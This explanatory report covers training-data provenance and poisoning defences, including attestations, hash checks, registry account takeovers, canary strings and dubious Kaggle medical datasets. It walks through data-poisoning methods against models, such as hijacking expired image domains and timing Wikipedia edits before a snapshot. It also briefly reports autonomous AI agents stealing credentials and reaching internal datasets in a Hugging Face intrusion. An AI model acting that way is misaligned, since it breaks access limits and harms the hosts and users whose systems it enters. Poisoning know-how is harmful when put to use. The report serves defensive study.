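An attestation is a signed statement that a named party or machine performed a specific step on specific data. In the in-toto framework, attestations can list the hashes of each step's input and output files. A checker can then confirm that each step started with exactly what the previous one produced.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses in-toto attestations to grade the evidence about how a package was built from its source code (*Sentry*, 2025). The table pairs the levels in SLSA's *Build* specification with possible equivalents for Quillmoor's file.

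| Level | Requirement for software | Protects against | Equivalent for a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | A file with no history |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes | Quillmoor describes how it assembled the file |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build | An outside labelling platform assembles the file and signs the record |
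| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | Quillmoor's staff can't interfere with the assembly or forge the record |

These levels cover the build, but most faults in a dataset enter earlier, when people write and label the items. The Source Track in version 1.2, which SLSA's *What's new* describes, is a closer match because it covers how people write and change source code.

The two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover datasets and models as well as software. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that produces CycloneDX lists and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers can see which entries rely on someone's claim. The paper also warns against treating any of these records as proof that a system is safe.

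### One dataset from collection to training

Suppose Quillmoor's contractors work on an outside platform that signs a record of every step, and the buyer keeps similar records.

| Stage | Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor submits an answer | Platform's attestation | This account submitted this text at this time | Who used the account, and whether a chatbot wrote the text |
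| A reviewer marks it | Platform's attestation, with the answer's hash | This account gave this mark to this exact answer | Whether the mark is right |
| The platform assembles the file | Attestation with the hashes of the inputs and the finished file | Every item in the file went through review | Whether the review was any good |
| The exchange lists the file | Quillmoor's signature and a log entry | Buyers who check the log have the same file | Whether anyone inspected it |
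| The buyer filters and mixes it | Buyer's attestation | The buyer's system used this version | What the data will do to a model |
| The buyer trains a model | Bill of materials and the model's hash | The buyer lists this dataset as a component | Whether the list is complete and true |

If a manager at Quillmoor adds 300 chatbot answers after the review, the check will fail because those answers have no earlier attestations. But if the manager submits the same answers through contractors' accounts, every check will pass. Op4G's paid "ants" could have produced a complete set of valid attestations in the same way.

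In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft describe a system they designed along these lines. It hashes both data and labels, splits large files into chunks so that a developer can check them during training, and puts signed records in a public ledger. Anyone with access to the records can trace a model back to its datasets. Stokes and colleagues write that matching hashes assure the system's integrity, but only in the security engineer's sense that the data has not changed since it was signed. Answers poisoned before Quillmoor signed the file would still match.

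### Links whose contents changed

Hashes help most clearly against changed-link poisoning, the split-view attack described earlier. For *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for expired domains in ten datasets that list links to images along with captions or names. They found that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M for $60.

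They then bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded requests for the missing images, without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, but could not change the captions. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as they intended 60% of the time. They also searched for real attacks and found none. One domain matched the pattern they were looking for, but its new owner was only showing adverts.

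A dataset's compiler can prevent the attack by publishing each image's hash, so that download software can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets' maintainers adopted such checks. But the checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. About 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed by August 2022, nine months after its release, so a strict check would have discarded about 45% of the dataset. Some compilers use perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a different image that still matches.

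The timing of the hash matters too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. If the compiler had computed hashes from a fresh download that day, they might have certified an attacker's images. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older collections of face photographs included hashes, but nearly all the third-party tools for downloading those collections ignored them.

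Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that hashes cannot stop. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots, and its software copies articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but an attacker who edits an article just before the software copies it can make the edit a permanent part of the snapshot. Every later download will contain the edit and still match the snapshot's hash. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying the snapshot long enough to include the volunteers' corrections.

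### Account takeovers at package registries

Package registries offer years of evidence about how these tools perform against real attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a publishing token for LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting programs to AI services, through Trivy, a security tool. They then uploaded versions of LiteLLM to PyPI that stole users' passwords and keys.

An attestation can expose this kind of theft, because a release uploaded with a stolen token may lack the usual record from the project's own publishing system. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if an earlier one had stronger evidence of its origin. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) replayed the rule on 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The rule flagged malicious releases in five, all involving packages that had published such evidence before. In a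 wider count of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had done so.

Attackers can also supply the missing evidence. Santos-Grueiro found that attackers could have used the access they already had to get 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule, and that they had published 119 other malicious versions through projects' own approved publishing systems. The rule also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had published a genuine security fix by hand.

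LiteLLM adopted PyPI's more secure publishing method after the March attack, but attackers struck again in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company accidentally published a file containing a master key in May, then removed the file without revoking the key. An attacker used the key to take control of the project's code. According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the project's own release pipeline then published the malicious version, so an attestation naming that pipeline would have been accurate.

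A dataset host could use a rule like pnpm's to flag an unsigned update to a dataset whose earlier versions were all signed. The host, like the software registries, would depend on uploaders to sign their files. On PyPI, only 17% of uploads in 2025 had an attestation.

### Names, scans and removal times

Some attackers upload a package whose name is one typo away from that of a popular package. PyPI (2025) flags suspiciously similar names when someone creates a project. It also checks for expired domains, since an attacker could buy the domain of a maintainer's email address and take over the account. Both checks would work on a dataset host, but the name check might raise more false alarms because datasets have many legitimate variants with similar names.

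Malware scanning carries over less well. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day, the scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so reviewers had to look at fewer than five of roughly 2,500 new packages. A dataset host can also scan for malicious code, as Hugging Face does, but a poisoned answer may contain no code that harms the computer storing it.

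Registries remove most malware quickly once someone reports it. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. But malware that nobody reports can stay up for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service, stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, and was downloaded 37,100 times.

Even fast removal may be too slow for a popular package. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious LiteLLM versions were online for two hours and 32 minutes in March, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. According to Martin, the October release was online for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times.

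PyPI recommends lock files, which fix the version and hash of every package, and cooldowns, which delay the installation of new releases. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstructed attacks, malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41.

Dataset buyers can easily adopt the lock file's approach by recording the hash of the version they inspected. A cooldown helps them only if someone finds the fault before the waiting period ends. The owner of a hijacked account might notice a strange upload within a day, but a backdoor may go undetected for months.

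### Why a withdrawn dataset keeps doing harm

Engineers can check software by rebuilding it. If two people compile the same source code under the same conditions and get files with the same hash, neither build machine has added anything. Quillmoor can't check its dataset this way, because 50 contractors who repeated the work would write 10,000 different answers.

Engineers can also often trace a program's fault to particular lines and test the program without them. But poisoned data does harm statistically, through the combined effect of many documents, so removing just one of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would probably have made no difference.

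Software and datasets differ most in what happens after a recall. A company that installed the malicious LiteLLM package can remove it, rebuild the affected machines and replace its stolen passwords. This may be expensive, but the steps are known. When an exchange withdraws a poisoned dataset, the models already trained on it do not change. Each developer has to retrain from a version of the model that predates the bad data, or try to remove the behaviour it caused with more training. Repeating a small fine-tuning run may take less than an hour, but repeating the first stage of training can take months.

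A recall therefore has to reach models as well as files. An exchange can notify its customers, and bills of materials can help those customers find the affected models. But most of the bills in the earlier study of Hugging Face models had no information about datasets.

### Proving which data trained a model

A bill of materials contains whatever the developer puts in it, so a buyer of the finished model, or a vendor who suspects unlicensed use of its data, may want stronger evidence.

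Secure hardware is the most practical source of evidence of which data a model was trained on. A protected processor can hash the dataset, the training program and the finished model, then sign a statement linking all three. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that typical language-model queries ran less than 7% slower on Nvidia's H100 processor in protected mode. Their test covered only running a model. Training one across thousands of processors also requires protected connections between them.

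Someone with physical access to the hardware can defeat it. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to read a server's memory traffic and extract keys that can be used to forge such statements. This is a serious weakness when a developer owns the machines meant to prove its honesty.

An auditor could instead repeat part of the training, an approach that Dami Choi and colleagues developed in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the auditor reruns some of the stretches between copies on the stated data. Suppose there are 100 equal stretches and the developer secretly used other data in five. An auditor who reruns ten at random has about a 42% chance of choosing at least one of the five, and uses 10% as much compute as the original training. The auditor also needs access to the data and the model, which many developers would refuse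 to give.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids that problem. It proves mathematically that the developer followed the stated procedure, and it reveals neither the data nor the model. But producing one takes a lot of computation. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system took 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters. A thousand such steps would take more than ten days, and Souly and colleagues' smallest language model had 60 times as many parameters.

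*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning, which needs far less computation than training from scratch. It also warns that verifying the training means little without credible claims about the data. Even a perfect proof would show only that the model was trained on Quillmoor's file, not that the file was poisoned.

Practice lags well behind these proposals. *Atlas* (2025), which proposes a framework for recording every stage of a model's lifecycle, reports that developers are only beginning to use SLSA for fine-tuning.

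### Canary strings

A canary string is a much easier way to trace a dataset. The vendor hides a long random string in the file and later checks whether a model can reproduce it. Suppose the string has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. If a tester supplies the first 24, the chance of guessing the last eight is about one in 4.3 billion. A model that completes them has almost certainly trained on the file or on a page that quoted the string.

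A vendor could put a different canary string in each buyer's copy. If a model from a company that never bought the data reproduces one buyer's string, the vendor knows that buyer's copy leaked. A broker could also use canaries to find models trained on a recalled dataset.

A failed test proves very little, because a model may not memorise a string that appeared only once or twice in its training data. Repeating the string makes memorisation more likely, but also makes it easier for a dishonest buyer to find and delete the string.

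Canaries can also help honest developers keep data out of training. BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models, has a shared canary in its files so that developers can filter them out, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

### Breaches of companies that hold data

An intermediary that holds many customers' data is an attractive target. Mercor confirmed a breach in early April 2026 and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Unconfirmed reports said that customers' datasets might also have been stolen. Nolan's article and Smalley's *Mercor confirms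 security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* both describe theft, and neither mentions altered training data.

Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). But by July the company was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion, so the long-term damage may have been modest.

An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software to run code on its machines. The danger came from that code rather than from anything a model might have learned from the data. An autonomous AI system then stole credentials and reached some internal datasets. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) identifies the attackers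 as OpenAI agents.

Hugging Face verified that its own software packages were clean, but for public datasets and models it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Public datasets are harder to verify because uploaders change them all the time, so a changed file is not suspicious in itself. If uploaders signed each version, the company could look for changes that lacked a valid signature.

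Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies, had two breaches in October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that hackers accessed datasets and billing records in the second breach. Greig reports access and theft but no alteration of data.

Poisoning would be harder to notice than theft, since a poisoner has no reason to demand a ransom or publish samples. A vendor that had logged its datasets' hashes before a breach could recompute them afterwards and identify every changed file. It would still have to inspect any answers that arrived while the attacker had access, because those would have no earlier hash.

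An attacker who steals a labelling company's gold items, reviewer instructions and filter settings can also use them later to write poisoned answers designed to pass the company's quality checks. After a breach, the company should therefore replace those checks as well as its passwords.

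## What happened when open dataset repositories hosted bad data?

In the best-documented cases of bad data on open repositories, people uploaded datasets of doubtful origin through ordinary accounts, not through a break-in, and other researchers trained medical models on them for years. Most of these cases were on Kaggle, which also runs machine-learning competitions and has belonged to Google since 2017. Kaggle had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*.

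### Two sets of patient records

*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, in which each row supposedly describes a patient. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction* used the stroke dataset and lists its columns, which include age, blood glucose, body mass index (BMI), marital status and whether the patient had a stroke. The stroke dataset's Kaggle page says only that the source is confidential and that the data are for educational use.

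Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had used one or both datasets to build clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease. Those models were cited in 86 review articles and a patent for a medical device. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Eleven models had become computer or phone tools, and two stroke risk calculators among them were still online.

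Three models trained on data of unknown origin had evidence of use in clinical practice. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. These are the authors' own statements, and authors may exaggerate to make their work look useful. The statements also don't show that a bad prediction harmed a patient.

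### What a reader should be able to find out

Gibson and colleagues assessed the datasets with nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues published the checklist in 2024 in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, and Gary Collins worked on both papers. The table shows the kind of information about data that researchers using the checklist should report.

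| Question | What the answer lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Did the data come from a trial, a registry or routine care? | Whether the source exists and can confirm the account |
| When did collection start and end? | Whether medical practice has changed since |
| Where, and at how many centres, did patients receive care? | Whether they resemble the patients the model will serve |
| Which patients were eligible? | Whom the data leave out |
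| How and when did someone establish the outcome? | Whether "stroke" means a brain scan or a patient's memory |

Both datasets scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the study. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how it was collected.

A zero doesn't prove that someone invented the patients, because a careless uploader could leave the same gaps. But the records also looked odd. Retraction Watch reports that they had thousands of duplicates and very few missing values.

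Duplicates are more suspicious when the measurements are precise. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 patients records age, sex, BMI to one decimal place and blood glucose to two. With 80 possible ages, 200 BMI values and 10,000 glucose values, all equally likely, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.16. Rounding BMI and glucose to whole numbers raises it to about 156. Real patients cluster around common values, so more of them would match, but thousands of exact matches on precise measurements would need an explanation.

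Hospital records normally have missing values because staff skip tests and patients skip appointments. If each of ten measurements is missing for 2% of patients, and the gaps are independent, about 18% of patients will have at least one gap.

Both signs can have innocent causes. An uploader may have deleted incomplete records, or copied rare cases so that a model would train on more of them. A forger can also avoid both signs in a few minutes by deleting duplicates and blanking some cells, so these checks catch only careless forgeries. Gibson and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody could verify the data, which was reason enough to keep the data out of research and medical practice.

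### Journals acted and Kaggle did not

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets, according to QUT. That is less than 6% of the 125, although several publishers were still investigating.

*Scientific Reports* published four of the notices between April and June, each headed *Retraction Note* (2026). They retracted papers by Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues; El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues; Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi; and Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues. The editors acted because nobody could confirm where the data came from or whether they were valid, and did not accuse anyone of fabricating data. Of the 19 authors, 11 disagreed with the retractions, two agreed and six did not reply.

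Kaggle has no such rule. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on its community to report metadata and provenance. The spokesperson said that the two datasets did not break its terms of service, and that synthetic data are legitimate on Kaggle but not intended as primary evidence for medical research. That defence would be stronger if the datasets had been labelled as synthetic. When Gibson complained, a representative said Kaggle was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, but that it was unclear what response he wanted.

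### The stroke photographs

The statistician Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, had also complained to Kaggle about a separate dataset of photographs that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. According to its page, the dataset contained 1,024 images of "different patients". The people pictured included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, some more than once, along with infants and many people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that strokes don't cause. According to *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a satirical but detailed blog post, the uploader had collected the pictures from Google Images for an experiment in generating images.

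A paper in *Scientific Reports* nevertheless used them to train a system for detecting strokes in real time. The journal retracted the paper on 29 June 2026.

Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that Barnett first told Kaggle the dataset was "scientific nonsense", but it stayed up. He then used a reverse image search to match four of its photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*, and alerted the journal. By July, the journal had complained to Kaggle about the copyright violation, and Kaggle had removed the dataset. Barnett said he would use the same approach again.

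Copyright complaints are easier for a host to handle than complaints about quality. A moderator can compare the two pictures, and the complaint comes from an owner who could sue. Judging quality may require medical knowledge, and it depends on how the data will be used. A picture of Stallone, for example, does no harm in an experiment on generating faces.

Kaggle could have tested the claim that there were 1,024 different patients without any medical knowledge. A program could have found exact copies in seconds by comparing hashes, and a moderator scrolling through the folder would have recognised the film stars. Even if a host can't judge the quality of data, it can require that the data match their description.

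The removal also left users uninformed. Kaggle notifies the uploader and explains how to appeal, but anyone else who visits the page sees only an error message. Kaggle did not answer when Retraction Watch asked how users learn of a removal. Deleting the page can also hinder later investigations. The retracted stroke paper also used a second set of photographs, which had already disappeared from Kaggle, and the editors wrote that the data could no longer be verified at their original source. A short notice giving the reason for removal and the hashes of the deleted files would warn users without distributing the photographs again.

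### Copies that outlast the original

An earlier case shows that one removal may achieve little. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, retired engineer Gerald Piosenka uploaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces to Kaggle in 2019. He had downloaded them from websites and labelled half of the children as autistic. Nobody could confirm the diagnoses without identifying the children, whose families had probably not agreed to this use.

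A Kaggle user raised these concerns in a public comment, and Piosenka dismissed them. Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022 for breaking its terms of service. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive and shared the link in comments on Kaggle. Two other users posted what appeared to be copies. One copy had grown to 3,374 images, according to Smut Clyde. The copies and comments disappeared only after a reporter contacted Google more than three years later.

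At least 90 publications cited some version of the dataset. The publisher Springer Nature searched its own publications and decided to retract 38. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* reports that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers issued expressions of concern about 25 more. These notices warn readers but leave the articles in place.

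Kaggle could have found exact copies by comparing hashes with those of the removed files, and many resized copies by using perceptual hashes.

### When popularity passes for quality

Naeem Ramzan, one of Hassan's co-authors, defended their stroke paper by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. *Unlocking stroke prediction*, by Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues, called it a "well-known secondary dataset" and concluded that the study did not need ethical approval. In July 2026, another preprint justified using the data because more than 100 articles had done so, a figure it took from the research by Barnett's team that had exposed the problem.

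Use by 25 earlier teams would be good evidence that the data is sound if each team had checked it. Suppose each team that checks has a 20% chance of noticing a problem. If all 25 check independently, the chance that none of them notices is about 0.4%, compared with 80% if only the first team checks and the rest trust it. A reader who sees 25 citations can't tell how many teams checked.

Some authors made the data look better than they were. According to Retraction Watch, different papers credited the stroke records to clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization, and health records from the consulting firm McKinsey, which can't all be right. Review articles further obscure where the data came from, because few readers go back from a review to the original data.

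Other researchers have been more candid. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its authors couldn't tell whether their 1,000 repository records came from real patients, and uses them only to test methods. This is reasonable, because a programmer can compare two algorithms on invented patients without claiming to have learned anything about disease.

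Kaggle adds to the problem by giving users rankings and badges for uploading popular datasets. Barnett said users might list these awards on their CVs. Collecting real patient records takes months of work and ethical approval, while a program can generate thousands of rows in seconds. If both earn the same badge, uploaders have little reason to collect real records. Badges also help attract other users, who may take them as a sign of quality. Kaggle could withhold badges from medical datasets without a named source, which would take less work than checking every upload.

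Gibson and colleagues recommend that repositories make provenance reporting mandatory. Some uploaders would lie, as some of the papers' authors apparently did, but a false statement would give Kaggle a reason to remove a dataset. It had no such reason when the uploader had said almost nothing.

### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face hosts much of the public text used to train language models. Its documentation describes scans for viruses, for passwords and keys accidentally left in files, and for code hidden in pickle files, which can run when the file is opened. These scans protect computers and accounts but don't assess the data. Dangerous code can also still get through, as the malicious dataset behind the July 2026 break-in shows.

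Uploaders can also restrict access to a dataset. Users then have to share their username and email address, and the uploader can approve each request by hand. This gives the uploader a list of people to warn if a fault appears. However, a dishonest uploader can use the same control to keep critics out.

Access limits don't stop copying either. Smut Clyde describes two collections of eye photographs that Kaggle had released only to competition entrants. Later papers claimed to have used them as public data, and unofficial copies of one collection circulated with no guarantee that they matched the original.

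Hugging Face users can report a dataset to the company or start a public discussion on the dataset's page. A discussion can warn later users who read it, even if the company does nothing.

The most serious known case involved LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M. The non-profit LAION had distributed this list of almost six billion image links through Hugging Face. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list linked to more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. A virus scan could not have found them, because the files on Hugging Face contained only links and text. LAION withdrew the list, then released a cleaned version in August 2024.

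The table compares this case with others at the two hosts.

| Dataset | Host | Main objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism photographs | Kaggle | No consent or confirmed diagnoses | Kaggle removed them within about three years of upload, but copies lasted until late 2025 |
| Stroke photographs | Kaggle | Wrong diagnoses, then copyright | They stayed up after complaints about quality, and came down by July 2026 after the copyright complaint |
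| Stroke records | Kaggle | No verifiable source | They were still online after the July 2026 removal of the photographs |
| LAION-5B | Hugging Face and others | Suspected images of child abuse | LAION withdrew it about 21 months after release, when the Stanford findings appeared |
| One million posts from the social network Bluesky | Hugging Face | No consent | The uploader, a Hugging Face employee, removed them within about a day in November 2024 |
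| About 12.6 million stories from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own | Hugging Face | Copyright | Hugging Face disabled access in 2025 after a complaint |

The removals mostly followed objections about consent, copyright or illegal content. The stroke records, whose main fault is that nobody can say whether they are real, stayed up. These cases all attracted public attention, so they leave out quiet fixes, such as an uploader correcting some labels after a user's comment. They therefore can't show which host is stricter.

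### Did openness help?

Open hosting let bad data spread, but it also made the faults easier to find. Gibson could download the records and look for duplicates without a contract or permission, and Barnett could run the photographs through a search engine. The papers that used the data were also public, so the team could trace where it had gone.

Openness helped again in a more recent case. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers that used fingerprint collections from Kaggle to train models that supposedly predict blood type. Researchers in Australia found that the prints appeared to come from a single older dataset with no information on blood type, so someone seems to have added the blood-type labels later. The researchers could make that connection because the older dataset was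 also on Kaggle. On a commercial exchange, they would probably have had to buy both datasets, and the sellers might have refused.

Even so, the discoveries came late. The stroke records had been on Kaggle for about five years when Gibson and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2026. Anyone could have checked the records, but nobody was responsible for doing so. People continued to use the data even after the fault was found.

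These cases can't show how common bad data are on open repositories. Gibson and colleagues chose two of the more than 550,000 datasets on Kaggle because they were popular and lacked clear provenance. The use of a dataset in medical papers can also be traced through public citations, but a company can train a private model on the same file without leaving a public record. The known faults were conspicuous, so forged data without duplicates or film stars might still be undetected, as might deliberately poisoned data.

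There is also no comparable study of private marketplaces. The available comparisons suggest that some of these problems are not unique to Kaggle. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known medical imaging datasets on provenance, and they averaged 0.4 out of 5. It used its own proposed standard, which expects a history for each annotation. The low scores don't mean that the images are fake, so poor documentation alone can't distinguish invented data from real data.

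Researchers can also produce many poor papers from real data. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak et al., 2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition using a genuine US national health survey. About four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Removing every fake dataset from Kaggle would therefore not stop researchers from misusing real data that is easy to obtain.

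Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to learn whether the problem is widespread or they "were just unlucky". The team does not appear to have published results yet. If it picked the datasets at random and found ten bad ones, the true share of bad datasets on the site would probably lie between about 5% and 18%. If it picked the most popular medical datasets, the result would be weak evidence about the rest of the site, but it would cover the data that researchers are most likely to use.

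## What do commercial and state-run exchanges check, and how much data do they handle?

Kaggle users could upload patient records without naming a source, and nobody was required to check the records. Commercial exchanges learn more about their sellers, but their contracts usually make the seller responsible for the data.

### Rules at three marketplaces

AWS Data Exchange offered more than 3,500 datasets from over 300 providers in January 2026, according to *AWS Data Exchange* (2026), a service description for UK government buyers. The datasets include satellite images, weather records and lists of large companies, so many buyers probably want them for business analysis rather than AI training. Snowflake, whose cloud software stores and analyses companies' data, runs a marketplace where its customers sell data and apps to each other. Defined.ai specialises in AI training data, such as speech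 recordings and labelled images, which it collects itself or licenses from suppliers.

The table compares their published rules.

| | AWS Data Exchange | Snowflake Marketplace | Defined.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Approved country and a review by AWS staff, plus tax and bank details for paid products | Registered business, with one profile per legal entity | Review of the supplier's company policies |
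| Review of the data | At AWS's discretion | Not routine, but possible after a credible complaint | Samples and a questionnaire for each dataset |
| What the seller guarantees | The right to sell, and legality | The right to sell, and legality | The right to share samples, and that they are representative |
| Refunds | Seller decides | Seller handles requests | None when a licence ends |
| Audits | Reviews and tests at AWS's discretion | Optional, and limited to security | Normally at most one a year per supplier |
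| Removal | At any time, for any reason | For breaking rules or creating risks | Supplier can lose its status |

AWS and Snowflake check sellers more closely than they check data. AWS staff must approve each seller, who must be a citizen, permanent resident or registered business of an eligible country. Sellers who charge must supply tax and bank details, but those who give data away don't. This exemption could suit someone distributing poisoned data, who doesn't need payment and wouldn't want investigators to trace a bank account.

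Snowflake's *Provider and consumer policies* allow only one profile per legal entity, so Sybil identities cost more than on a site with free accounts. But a dishonest seller can register another company, which in the United States usually costs less than $500 in filing fees. The earlier vendor gained by hiding a fault if the chance of discovery was below 40%, and an extra $500 lowers that threshold only to 39.6%. Identity checks also do little to prevent fraud by established firms. Op4G, a real company with real clients, sold fabricated survey answers for most of a decade.

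Snowflake inspects software much more thoroughly than data. It scans apps for security problems, tests whether public apps work as advertised, and runs the examples that come with AI products. It does not review datasets "in the normal course". One practical reason is that a tester can see within minutes whether an app runs, but not whether 10,000 programming answers are right. Snowflake could still count the rows and look for duplicates with little effort.

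Snowflake's disclosure rules have a similar gap. Sellers of AI products must name any language model the product uses, but the policies do not require sellers of datasets to disclose whether a model generated the rows. Dataset sellers must accurately describe geographical coverage, update frequency and completeness.

AWS's seller terms allow it to review or test any product, including to check its description, but don't commit it to doing so (AWS, 2026). AWS says it requires an additional review before sellers can offer sensitive personal data, and that it removes products that include such data without that approval.

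Defined.ai looks at more of the data. Under *Defined.ai's Supplier Program*, a supplier submits samples, completes a questionnaire about each category of data, and repeats this step for every new set of samples. The supplier also guarantees that its samples are representative, which anyone with the full dataset can test. Suppose a sample of 200 items has four wrong labels, but a check of the delivered dataset finds that 8% are wrong. A random sample of that dataset would have four or fewer errors only about 0.03% of the time, so Defined.ai would have good grounds for a complaint.

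### Who pays when the data are bad

Snowflake makes sellers solely responsible for the accuracy of their data and accepts no duty to review it. AWS sellers guarantee that they have the right to sell the data and that the sale is lawful, and separate Data Exchange terms add further conditions. On both exchanges, a buyer's protection against wrong labels depends heavily on its contract with the seller. AWS supplies a template contract that covers warranties, but sellers may edit or replace it. AWS sellers must also state a refund policy, but they may choose to give no refunds.

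AWS handles payments, so it can withhold any that it suspects are fraudulent. But it normally pays sellers at the end of each month, before some faults are discovered.

Defined.ai's suppliers promise it more than it promises its customers. Under its standard *Data License Agreement* (2022), Defined.ai provides data "as is", without guaranteeing that they are accurate or complete, and limits its liability to what the customer paid. If a developer has to spend $400,000 on retraining because of a faulty $50,000 dataset, it can recover at most $50,000. Defined.ai does agree to cover certain third-party copyright and privacy claims. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

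Defined.ai must normally give a supplier at least 15 business days' notice of an audit. A supplier that had used chatbots would therefore have at least three weeks to alter its own records, though it could not change those kept by an outside platform.

AWS can ban a seller with 30 days' notice, but the banned seller must normally keep supplying existing subscribers for at least 90 days. This protects a business that relies on a weather feed, for example. AWS can also cut off subscribers' access, so the rule does not have to keep poisoned data available. AWS automatically notifies subscribers when a seller publishes a new revision, which may correct an earlier one, and it could use the same channel to send warnings.

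### Promises and practice

Defined.ai's *AI Governance Pack* (2026) describes much better records than the Kaggle datasets had. Suppliers must link each item to its source and to any consent it requires, and disclose how they labelled and changed the data. Different teams create and validate the data. The outside audits it names, however, certify information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and privacy management (ISO/IEC 27701), so a company could pass both while selling data with many wrong labels.

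The standard licence may also hinder an investigation, because it forbids customers from trying to discover the source of the data or how they were compiled. Read literally, this ban could stop a developer from tracing a suspicious answer to the contractor who wrote it, even though the *AI Governance Pack* promises customers records of where the data came from. A buyer would be wise to resolve this conflict before signing.

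The three marketplaces' rules include no figures on how many datasets staff have examined or rejected for poor quality. Such counts would be hard to interpret, because few rejections could mean either good sellers or careless reviewers. A better test would be for an auditor, with the operator's permission, to submit datasets with known faults and count how many get listed. If 18 out of 20 were listed, buyers would learn that reviewers miss most of these faults, which they couldn't learn from a policy document.

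### Consumer profiles tested against known facts

The best evidence on the accuracy of brokered data comes from advertising. Data brokers sell profiles of internet users that include guesses about their age, gender and interests, often based on their browsing. A researcher who already knows a person's age can easily check the guess.

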